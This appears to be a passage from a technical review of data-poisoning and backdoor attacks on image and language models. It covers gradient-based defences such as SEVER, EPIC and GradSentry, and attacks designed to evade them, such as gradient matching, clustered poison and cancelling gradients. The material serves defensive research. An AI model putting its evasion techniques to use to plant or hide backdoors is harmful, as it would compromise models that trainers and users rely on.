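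Norm bounds were less effective on text and when there were more attackers. In a word-prediction model trained on Reddit comments, a bound of 10 lowered the success rate of three backdoor sentences from about 80% to between 60% and 70%. When half of the 100 clients in the digit test were malicious, the backdoor still worked 47% of the time with a bound of 5.

The server also has to enforce the limit. When Naseri and colleagues had each client clip and add noise during its own training, attackers who skipped both did better than with no defence, probably because the honest updates had become weaker and noisier. Enforcement is harder if encryption hides individual updates from the server. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could then prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit.

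### Tests on language models

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters to classify 67,349 short texts by sentiment. They poisoned texts by inserting the meaningless word "cf" at a random position and setting the label to the attacker's choice. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Poisoned texts | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
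|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

A model trained on clean data without DP-SGD had an accuracy of 95.8%. With 67 poisoned texts, DP-SGD at ε = 8 almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than two points. With 3,367 poisoned texts, neither setting gave much protection.

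This pattern follows the trend of the group bound, as Waheed and colleagues say, but the bound is far too weak to explain the numbers. Even at ε = 1, it allows a factor of about 10²⁹ for 67 examples. The attack's success also hardly differs between the two settings, although their guarantees are very different. Both settings use clipping, which may provide most of the protection, but Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping without noise.

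They also tried ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a text less probable under a language model. It kept the attack's success rate at 7% to 8% regardless of the number of poisoned texts, and lowered accuracy by about two points. DP-SGD was therefore slightly better than ONION against 67 poisoned texts and far worse against 3,367. But the trigger, "cf", was easy for ONION to detect, and one made of ordinary words would be harder.

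DP-SGD can reduce a model's performance far more when fine-tuning has to teach it a difficult skill. Two studies measured this when testing DP-SGD as a defence against theft of the fine-tuning data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Llama3.1-8B trained on 5,000 mathematics problems lost 67% to 91% of its accuracy under DP-SGD, with ε between 4 and 16 in the settings reported. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) found that an ε of 4 stopped its attack completely but removed more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning.

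Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, tested a kind of clipping that needs less computation. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns from the probability a teacher model gives each token. Each token's gradient is multiplied by a weight, which is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's. If the teacher has a backdoor and a few training prompts contain its trigger, the student can learn the backdoor too. When ten of about a thousand prompts contained the trigger, a three-billion-parameter student trained with a common version of the method was almost unaffected after eight epochs, but after 16 the trigger worked 67% of the time.

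The defence limits the weight to a range from −τ to τ, which caps how strongly the teacher's preference can affect any one token. In several settings the backdoor took more epochs to appear, but the advantage over unclipped training sometimes shrank as training went on. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop training, because the student keeps refusing harmful requests that don't contain it.

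## Detecting poison from the direction and structure of gradients

Some detectors use the direction of each gradient, its distance from its neighbours, or its structure as a matrix, because gradient size often doesn't identify poisoned examples. A poisoned example with a correct label may never have a large gradient, and the gradient of one with a wrong label is no longer large once the model has learned the example. Clipping limits the effect of poisoned examples but doesn't identify them either.

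Because models have so many parameters, a poisoned gradient can have an unusual direction even when its norm looks normal. Suppose genuine gradients vary independently in 10,000 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Their norms are then about 100, give or take 0.7. If poisoning shifts a gradient by 5 in one direction, its norm rises only to about 100.1, so a ranking by norm would miss it. But along the shifted direction, it lies five standard deviations from the average. Hong and colleagues had already observed that poisoned gradients differ from clean ones in direction as well as size. Finding the right direction is difficult without knowing which examples are poisoned.

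### SEVER

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that finds the direction in which gradients vary most. The method works with any model trained by minimising an average loss.

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient gᵢ at the final parameters and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, in which these centred gradients have the largest total squared length.
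4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

Suppose a model has two parameters and twelve training examples, three of them poisoned. Training has converged, so the examples' gradients average to zero.

| Examples | Gradient | Norm | SEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 poisoned | (0, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| 2 genuine | (3, −1) and (−3, −1) | 3.16 | 1 |
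| 2 genuine | (2, −1) and (−2, −1) | 2.24 | 1 |
| 2 genuine | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| 3 genuine | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The squared vertical entries add up to 36 and the squared horizontal entries to 28, so v is vertical. SEVER ranks the three poisoned examples first, while a filter based on the norm would first remove two genuine ones.

With only one poisoned example, the result reverses. If its gradient is still (0, 3), each of the nine genuine gradients must have a vertical entry of −1/3 to keep the average at zero. The vertical total falls to 10, so v becomes horizontal. The poisoned example now scores 0, and two genuine examples score 9.

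In the theoretical version, SEVER stops when the scores add up to less than a set limit. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and removes everything at or above it. An example's chance of removal is proportional to its score, so if the poisoned examples have more than half of the total score, SEVER removes more poisoned than genuine examples on average. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a fixed fraction of the data in each round. They based that fraction on the amount of poison they had added, which a real trainer wouldn't know.

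SEVER has a proven guarantee when a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the genuine gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their average is close to that of the population they came from. With a probability of at least 90%, it finds parameters at which the population's average gradient has a norm of at most a constant times σ√ε, apart from the error of the training procedure itself. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Naive outlier removal can only tolerate a poisoned share of about 1/√d with d parameters, or 1% for 10,000 parameters.

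Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on linear models. On a spam dataset of 4,137 training emails, the classifier's error was 3% without poison. They then tried many versions of an attack with 1% poison. SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, while the worst errors of the other methods, including filters based on gradient norm, were between 13.4% and 20.5%. In a separate regression test, most of these other filters did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded genuine examples, which increased the share of poison.

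With 3% poison, SEVER's worst error on the spam data was 13.5% after two rounds of removal. The classifier was a support vector machine, so examples it classified correctly by a sufficient margin had a gradient of exactly zero. Some of the poisoned emails had zero gradients at first, and SEVER could detect them only after it had removed others and retrained the model. A third round reduced the error on the hardest attacks to at most 7.4%.

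SEVER's guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor, because it only concerns the loss on genuine data, which a backdoor doesn't have to raise. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried several methods of this type in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and found that they did not reliably detect backdoor examples. One likely reason is that SEVER computes gradients after training, when the network has already learned the backdoor and the poisoned examples' gradients have shrunk.

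### Why a small share of poison is hard to find

Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method runs SEVER's calculation one class at a time, on a network's internal representations of the examples instead of their gradients. Unlike gradients, these representations don't vanish once the network has learned an example. The network may even amplify the trigger in them, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label.

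They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger, to a class of 5,000. It removed enough of the poisoned images, often all of them, that the retrained network responded to the trigger about as rarely as one trained on clean data. In the least successful test reported, 57 of the 250 images remained, but the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

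Both methods depend on the poison making up a sizeable share of the data. Suppose clean and poisoned examples each have variance σ² in every direction, and their averages are a distance Δ apart. If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the variance along the line between the two averages is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

With Δ = 5σ, this is 3.25σ² when 10% of the data is poisoned, 1.25σ² at 1%, and 1.02σ² at 0.1%. In real images, lighting or background could easily cause more variation than that, and the method would then pick the wrong direction.

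Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires a distance of 7.7σ with 10% poison, 24σ with 1% and 77σ with 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they note that the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary. The distance required for the guarantee nevertheless grows as the share of poison shrinks, while attacks can work even with small shares. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code, and every attack in it succeeded completely, even with 1% poison.

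Correctly labelled poison may not stand out in the representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of about 800 images that included 100 poisoned images with correct labels. Even when given the class to examine and allowed to remove 135 images, the method removed none of the poisoned ones in most tests. Random removal would have caught about 15. The poisoned images must have been closer to the average than many clean ones along the direction the method used.

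Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that the trainer also has to know roughly how much poison there is to decide how many examples to remove. Their alternative, Telltale, uses losses instead of gradients. It records how each example's loss fluctuates after the model has converged, converts the fluctuations into frequencies, and looks for examples with an unusual pattern. In their tests, it caught at least 95.5% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones.

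### EPIC

SEVER looks for poisoned gradients that share a direction, but some attacks produce poisoned gradients that have little in common. In a gradient-matching attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one image, the target. The attacker slightly alters some correctly labelled training images until their average gradient points in nearly the same direction as the target's gradient would with the wrong label. Training on the altered images then has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled target.

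Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, trained a network from scratch with 500 poisoned images and found that only about 8% were "effective", meaning that the attack succeeded with them alone and failed without them. When they trained only the last layer of an existing network, about 90% were effective, because the attacker had far fewer gradient entries to match.

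Filtering by loss mostly removed clean images, because the effective poisoned images did not have the highest loss. However, their gradients became isolated early in training, meaning they were unlike both the rest of their class and each other. These gradients can be unlike each other even though they all move towards the target's gradient. If two gradients each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient and nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is only 0.09.

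Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, starts after 10 to 30 epochs of ordinary training and then removes isolated examples every few epochs.

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is much cheaper than the full gradient.
2. In each class, choose a set of "medoids", which are examples picked so that every other example is as close as possible to one of them. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
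3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid.
4. Drop every medoid that has no other examples assigned to it.

Using more medoids makes EPIC drop more examples. Suppose the gradients in one class are the single numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 5. With three medoids, the groups are {0, 0.1, 0.2}, {1.0, 1.1} and {5}, so EPIC drops only the example at 5. With four medoids, the other five examples must form three groups, so at least one of those groups has a single member and EPIC drops a genuine example too.

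The next table shows results for the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered 1% of the images, and training lasted 200 epochs.

| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% |

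With 10% medoids, EPIC gave about the same protection as DP-SGD and much better accuracy, though the model still made about 50% more mistakes than an undefended one. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from dropping rare genuine images, which, like poisons, have few neighbours. Chhabra and colleagues' search for outlying gradients has the same weakness.

EPIC was less effective against a backdoor made by a similar method, reducing the backdoor's success rate from 79% to 12%. It could fail altogether against many poisoned examples with similar gradients, such as images with the same patch, because they would form their own group and stay in the data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about EPIC would try to create such groups. They argue that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this.

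### Activation gradients

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, use a gradient that doesn't shrink as the model learns an example. They differentiate the raw score the model gives to the example's label with respect to the activations, the outputs of a layer inside the network. The gradients discussed so far come from the loss.

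In the last layer, the score for class k is the dot product of a row of weights, W_k, and the features h, so its derivative with respect to h is W_k, no matter how well the model has learned the example. That derivative is the same for every example with the same label, so it can't separate clean examples from poisoned ones. In earlier layers, the derivative also depends on the input. Yuan and colleagues found the clearest separation in fairly late convolutional layers.

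A backdoored model gives the same label to clean images of the attacked class and images with the trigger, but for different reasons. Yuan and colleagues therefore expected the activation gradients in that class to point in more varied directions than those in other classes.

To measure this, they need at least one example from each class that they know is clean. Let r be the activation gradient of the clean example, and let f be the gradient in the class that makes the largest angle with r. For each example i, let aᵢ be the cosine similarity of its gradient to r, and bᵢ its similarity to f. The dispersion of the class is

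ρ = √(average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

If all the gradients in a class are nearly parallel, aᵢ and bᵢ are both close to 1 and ρ is close to 0. If the clean gradients point one way and the poisoned ones are perpendicular to them, every difference is either 1 or −1, so ρ is 1. Unlike SEVER's variance, ρ doesn't depend on a large share of poison, because a single perpendicular gradient would become f and also give ρ = 1. But one odd genuine image could have the same effect.

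The detector then checks whether any class has an unusually high dispersion. It scores each class by subtracting the median dispersion of all classes and dividing by 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. For example, if the median is 0.10 and the median distance from it is 0.01, a class with a dispersion of 0.40 gets a score of about 20. The detector computes these scores for every layer, chooses the layer with the highest one, and marks the classes above a threshold as attacked. If the attacker targeted every class, none stands out, so the detector falls back on a fixed dispersion threshold of 0.3.

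Within an attacked class, each example gets a closeness score:

sᵢ = (1 − bᵢ) / ((1 − bᵢ) + (1 − aᵢ))

An image with similarities of 0.9 to r and 0.1 to f scores 0.9, while one with 0.1 to r and 0.99 to f scores about 0.01. The detector removes images that score below 0.05, finds a new f among the rest, and repeats until none are left. It then selects an earlier round, where the distribution of scores had become stable, as the stopping point.

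Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with twelve attacks, ten known clean images per class, and 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. The detector caught 96.7% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. It also caught nearly all of the poison in the two attacks that use correctly labelled images.

They also tried to defeat the detector by blending a faint trigger into images that already belonged to the attacked class. They tested two trigger strengths, at which the attack succeeded 51% and 88% of the time, and the standard detector found none of the poisoned images at either. Averaging over the 200 most distant gradients instead of using a single f brought detection back above 99% at both strengths, but for the weaker trigger it also flagged 11% of the clean images.

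### GradSentry

Detecting poison by comparing examples with each other is harder when very few or most of them are poisoned. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead score each example from its own gradient before fine-tuning a language model. They use the gradient of the last layer's weights, a matrix G with one row per vocabulary token and one column per internal feature. G is the sum of (p − y)hᵀ over the positions in the text.

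Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column and a row. In the standard way of doing this, the singular value decomposition, the patterns are perpendicular to each other, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give their strengths. To save time, GradSentry keeps only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns of G, and computes the k = 16 largest singular values. It divides each by their total, qⱼ = σⱼ/(σ₁ + … + σ_k), and calculates the normalised entropy:

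H = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q_k log q_k) / log k

H is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all k are equally strong. With k = 4, for example, singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give H = 0.51, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 give H = 0.92. Clipping changes neither H nor kurtosis.

Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to have a higher entropy, because they teach the model both the normal task and the response to the trigger. GradSentry removes every example that scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, it draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores. If the curve has two clear peaks, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones, the threshold is the lowest point between them. Otherwise, the threshold is 0.7.

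GradSentry was tested on four question-and-answer datasets used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the examples poisoned by one of four methods. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and method, and the backdoor never worked in the models trained on the remaining data.

It was less consistent at sparing genuine examples. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

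F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If recall is 100%, precision is F1/(2 − F1). F1 was above 99% on the FreebaseQA and CoQA datasets and about 97.5% on NQ, but only 70% to 73% on WebQA.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. The attacker adds ordinary sentences to each poisoned question and keeps at least half of the correct answer before the malicious text. Recall stayed at 100%. On WebQA, F1 was 72.6% when the attacker kept half of the answer, so only about 57% of the flagged examples were poisoned. The dataset had 340 poisoned examples, so GradSentry removed about 257 genuine ones, or 8% of the genuine data. F1 was about as low without the adaptive attack, so the attack did not cause the low score.

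An older method, GraCeFul, may have made a better trade-off on WebQA. It groups similar gradients and removes the group it classifies as poisoned. In the test with rare trigger words, it missed 39 of the 340 poisoned examples, but the backdoor still didn't work, and the method's F1 of 93.9% implies that it removed no genuine examples.

GradSentry's results may also depend on answer length. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a gradient matrix from an answer of T tokens has at most T nonzero singular values, so its entropy is at most log T/log 16. For a six-token answer, that limit is 0.65, which is below the default threshold of 0.7 whatever the answer's content. Every attack in the paper added the same invitation to click a link for more information to the answer, so the filter may have partly detected that poisoned answers were longer. The adaptive attack kept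 this text and therefore didn't test that possibility. A fairer test would use a malicious answer as short as the genuine ones.

Detection also depends on which layer the gradients come from. When Zhao and colleagues used gradients from many of the earlier layers, F1 was about 18.2%, the same score a filter would get by flagging every example in a dataset that is 10% poison.

### Problems with the comparisons

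Researchers usually evaluate a new detector by comparing it with older ones, but the results depend heavily on the settings. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, spectral signatures caught only 28% of the poisoned images in an attack that blended a cartoon into 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, because of a limit on how many images the method removed. The reported error rates imply that it removed only about 1,420 images, so even a perfect ranking couldn't have caught more than 28% of the poison. About 98% of the images it removed were poisoned.

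Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that such problems are common. They report that 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for evaluation, and only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most tests used conspicuous triggers and wrong labels.

They also ran over 3,000 experiments of their own. On CIFAR-100, attacks on models defended by spectral signatures succeeded on average 41% of the time with 0.5% poison and 95% of the time with 20% poison. For more than half of the defences they tested, the attack success rate varied considerably across ten repeats of the same experiment. They tested only images and used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made some defences look worse than they are.

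They did not test SEVER, EPIC, activation gradients or GradSentry, but some of their criticisms apply to these methods too. The main evidence for EPIC comes from CIFAR-10, and Yuan and colleagues' main results are for 5% or 10% poison. GradSentry has been tested with poison shares from 1% to 90%, but always with the same malicious text.

### When only a few hundred documents are poisoned

An attacker may need far less poison than most of these tests include. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger, though 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

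At such a low share, even a rare error on genuine data produces far more false alarms than correct detections. If a share π of the data is poisoned and a filter catches all of it, but also flags a share f of the genuine data, its precision is

P = π / (π + (1 − π)f)

Zhao and colleagues measured how often GradSentry flagged genuine examples in data with no poison. The rate was 0.06% on FreebaseQA and CoQA, 0.58% on NQ and 10.6% on WebQA. The table shows the precision each rate would give.

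| Poisoned share | f = 0.06% | f = 0.58% | f = 10.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| 1% | 94% | 64% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 0.00016% | 0.27% | 0.03% | 0.002% |

The share in the third row is roughly the one at which the backdoor in the earlier sentiment test almost always worked. The last row is for Souly and colleagues' largest model, which was trained on about 260 billion tokens, or roughly 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, the filter would flag about 93,000 genuine documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be below two in a million.

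As with canaries, low precision matters less to a trainer who only wants to remove the planted examples, since discarding 93,000 documents loses only 0.06% of the data. Recall matters more. To reduce 250 poisoned documents to 100, a number that failed to install the backdoor, the filter would have to catch at least 60% of them. If the attacker planted 1,000, it would have to catch at least 90%.

None of these detectors has been shown to do this in pretraining data. With a poisoned share of 0.00016%, spectral signatures would meet Tran and colleagues' condition only if the clean and poisoned averages were more than 1,900 standard deviations apart. In the CIFAR-10 tests, dividing the data by label raised the poisoned share to between 5% and 10% in the attacked class, but ordinary web text has no labels.

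GradSentry scores each document separately, but it sets its threshold from the distribution of all the scores, and the scores of 250 poisoned documents among 155 million would not form a visible peak. It would then use its default threshold of 0.7. On one of the question-answering datasets, the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 for some models to 0.80 for others, so the default could remove far too many genuine documents. The documents would also be web pages, which are usually much longer than the answers in those datasets and so could have a high entropy without any poison.

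## Attacks designed to defeat gradient scores

Most of the planted examples in the tests so far were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows how a filter ranks examples can keep the poisoned examples' scores just below the cutoff, or cause the filter to discard examples that were counteracting the poison. The attacker can also rely on ordinary training data to produce part of the attack's effect.

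### Poison that looks ordinary one example at a time

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that poison can pass several kinds of outlier filter. In their tests, the trainer removes the most unusual 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker can add 3% poison and knows the genuine data, the test data and the training procedure. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters.

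They used five filters, none of which scored gradients. Two measured how far an example lies from its class average, one in every direction and the other only along the line between the two class averages. The other three used the example's loss, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and how much of it lies outside the data's main directions.

A small amount of poison barely moves the class averages, so the attacker can treat the limits set by the first two filters as fixed and search for the most damaging points inside them. The other three filters adapt more to the data, but a tight cluster of poisoned points can get past them. Each point in the cluster has close neighbours, and a model that fits one fits them all, which keeps their losses low. Clustering doesn't have to weaken the attack, because Koh and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, two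 distinct points, one per class, can do anything a more varied set can, provided the filter's limits are convex and fixed. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

Against each of the five filters, the best attack raised the error from 3% without poison to at least 24% on the Enron spam emails, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. One of the attacks had almost no effect on a task with two handwritten digits, so success depends heavily on the dataset.

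Filters based on gradient norm might not have worked better. In tests by Diakonikolas and colleagues, apparently on the same emails, these filters did much worse than SEVER, which looks for the direction in which gradients vary most.

### A canary that tries to hide

Modi and colleagues tried to design an image that would escape their own filter and still be detectable in an audit. They started with an image from class 1, labelled it 0, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

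(initial model's loss on the canary) + λ · max(0, ‖g‖∞ − τ)

Here g is the canary's gradient in the epoch when the filter removes it, and τ is the filter's cutoff in that epoch. The first term makes the image fit its wrong label better. The second penalises any excess over the cutoff, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The attack made 50 adjustments, with three training runs for each to find out when the filter would drop the image.

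Without the penalty, the filter dropped the canary image after about 6 of the 100 epochs on average. With the penalty, the image lasted longest at λ = 0.1, where it stayed in training for 16.7 epochs. Raising λ to 100 reduced this to 14.

The canary that lasted longest was also easier to miss in an audit. Without the filter, its audited privacy loss was 1.962, compared with 2.453 for the original image. With the filter, the losses were 0 and 0.65.

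Keeping an example's gradient small conflicts with making the example affect the model, because the gradient describes how the model would have to change to fit it. If the model already classifies an image labeled 0 as a 0, it has little to learn from the image, and training with or without it gives similar models. If the model has to change a lot to fit the image, the gradient stays large until the model has learned it. The gradients of most genuine examples shrink during training, so an image that the model is slow to learn tends to rise in a ranking by gradient score.

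This conflict is weaker for the filter's default score, the L-infinity norm. A gradient spread evenly over many weights has a low score but could, in principle, still strongly affect the model.

The search was also not designed to find the best possible canary, since neither term rewards a difference between models trained with and without the image. Modi and colleagues used the initial model's loss as a stand-in because optimising the final loss would have required differentiating through the whole of training. But the initial network was untrained, so its loss is a weak indication of what a trained model would reveal. The metagradient method described earlier differentiates through training, and adding a penalty for exceeding the cutoff would make its canaries a harder test of the filter.

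### Many gradients just below the cutoff

A group of planted examples can avoid the same conflict because each one can have a modest gradient. Modi and colleagues tested this with an attacker who sets gradients directly and has watched an earlier training run. The filter drops the five highest-scoring examples in each class after every epoch, so the sixth stays. The researchers recorded the sixth-highest gradient norm in one class at each epoch and took the lowest of these values. They then planted 500 copies of a gradient with that norm and a single nonzero entry.

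The audited loss for the group was 27.26 with or without the filter. The copies all push on the same parameter, so 500 of them have 500 times the effect of one. The effects of poisoned examples that share a trigger add up in the same way, and a filter that scores examples separately doesn't measure the total.

The figure of 27.26 is probably close to the highest value the audit could give. Even if an auditor makes no mistakes with 200 models on each side, each error rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Under the Gaussian assumption described earlier, those error rates give a loss of about 27.3, whereas the direct calculation gives about 4.2. The filter may therefore have weakened the group's effect without changing the result, although the auditor could apparently still tell the two sets of models apart almost every time.

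As with the earlier group of 500 mislabelled images, the loss for a whole group can exceed the theoretical bound for a single example.

### Imitating a useful direction

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) introduced the gradient-matching attack that Yang and colleagues later used to test EPIC, their filter for isolated gradients. The attack makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient resembles that of a mislabelled target image. Adding the mislabelled target itself would be simpler, but a person checking the data could spot it.

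If g* is the gradient of the mislabelled target and g₁ to g_P are the gradients of the P altered images, the attacker minimises

1 − cosine similarity of g* and (g₁ + … + g_P)

The formula leaves out the gradients' sizes because they vary too much during training for the attacker to match them at every stage. Matching the direction is enough, because if the update has a positive dot product with the update that the mislabelled target would cause, a small enough step makes the wrong label more likely.

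The attack needs only one trained model and the images to be altered, not the rest of the training data. It worked on a 34-layer network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the attacker altered 0.1% of the images. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues reported that strong differential privacy was the only existing defence that even partly worked against these attacks. Later defences did better. EPIC, for example, stopped most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy much less than DP-SGD did.

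### Cancelling the genuine gradients

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, refined one of the attacks by Koh and colleagues. The attacker first chooses the parameters of a bad model and then designs poison that makes training settle there. Gradient descent can settle only where the average gradient is zero, so at those parameters the poison has to cancel the gradients of the genuine data. If ḡ is the average genuine gradient, p̄ is the average poisoned gradient, and there are r poisoned examples for every genuine one, the condition is

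ḡ + r · p̄ = 0

The average poisoned gradient must therefore point exactly opposite to the average genuine one and be 1/r times as long. With 3% poison it is 33 times as long, but with equal numbers of poisoned and genuine examples it is the same length. Hong and colleagues expected all untargeted attacks to produce gradients that are much larger than clean ones and point the opposite way. Gradients that cancel the genuine ones fit that description when poison is scarce, but an attacker with more poison can use smaller gradients.

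Even a small amount of poison may not stand out when examples are ranked by gradient norm. Genuine gradients partly cancel when averaged, so many of them can be much longer than the average, ḡ.

Cancelling the genuine gradients can also be impossible with too few poisoned examples. In logistic regression with target parameters w, the gradient on an input x is −x/(1 + exp(t)), where t is the dot product of w and x, and the sign of x is reversed for one of the two classes. The dot product of this gradient with w is −t/(1 + exp(t)), which is never below about −0.28. If the average genuine gradient has a dot product of 0.56 with w, the attacker needs at least two poisoned examples for every genuine one. More extreme inputs don't help because the prediction error shrinks faster than the input grows, which is also why stronger triggers can backfire. Least-squares regression has no such limit if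 inputs and labels can take any value.

On MNIST, 3% poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by about 23 percentage points. A version of gradient matching adapted to the same goal lowered it by 3.3 points. Lu and colleagues also tested the cancelling attack against SEVER. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with the amount of poison given as a share of the genuine data.

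| Model | Poison added | No defence | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 67.01 | 65.01 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 |

SEVER recovered ten points for logistic regression with 3% poison but only two when the attacker doubled the size of the dataset. This fits the equation, since the average poisoned gradient can be smaller when there is more poison.

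Some of the poisoned images had pixel values outside the range found in genuine ones. When Lu and colleagues forced the values into that range, the attack was weaker, but SEVER also removed less of its effect. With 3% poison, logistic regression lost 11.28 points of accuracy without SEVER and 9.66 with it.

### Turning the filter against the data

An attacker could also use a filter to remove data that the trainer needs. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but leave it out of their attacks. Modi and colleagues later tested a related idea on MNIST by planting two groups of gradients that cancel each other.

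The first group of canaries has 500 gradients of size 1, and the second has 600 gradients of size 5/6 that point the opposite way. Each group totals 500, so they cancel. The filter ranks the first group higher and removes it, so the second group's gradients are no longer cancelled. If all the canaries have the same label, a filter that drops five examples per class per epoch removes exactly 500 of them in 100 epochs. The audited loss for the whole group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it.

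The paper's text describes the loss without the filter as "near zero", but its table gives 4.43. Under the Gaussian assumption, that corresponds to an auditor who is right about 69% of the time, so the canaries were detectable even without the filter. This may be because DP-SGD draws its batches at random. If each canary has a 1% chance of entering a batch, the two groups cancel on average, but their sum in a single batch has a standard deviation of about 3. The auditor might notice that extra variation. The filter still made the canaries much easier to detect, raising the loss to 27.26, which corresponds to an auditor who is right at least 98% of the time.

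The attacker has to know how many examples the filter will remove. In another test, the first group had 10 canaries and the second had 5. The filter dropped one example per epoch from the whole dataset and ran long enough to remove both groups, and the audited loss was zero.

Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with real inputs. They used a single-layer network, where the input largely determines the direction of the gradient, and tried three kinds of input for the first group:

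- inputs with one very large entry;
- random inputs with a large overall norm;
- inputs optimised to produce large gradients.

The filter consistently removed only about 1% of the canaries, too few to upset the balance between the groups. The size of the gradients was difficult to control because it changes with the prediction error as the model learns.

Lu and colleagues' attack also uses real inputs, but it only has to make the gradients cancel at one chosen set of parameters. An attacker who wants the filter to remove good data has to keep the two groups in the order the attack needs throughout training. A trainer who computes the gradients in-house and lets no one else set them is safe from the published version of this attack, but three failed designs don't prove that real inputs can never make it work.

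### Poison that works only alongside clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports poisoned data that does little by itself but creates a backdoor once the trainer adds clean data. The attacks above instead work against clean data or try to blend in with it. Earlier work had suggested that extra clean data would weaken a backdoor or make little difference.

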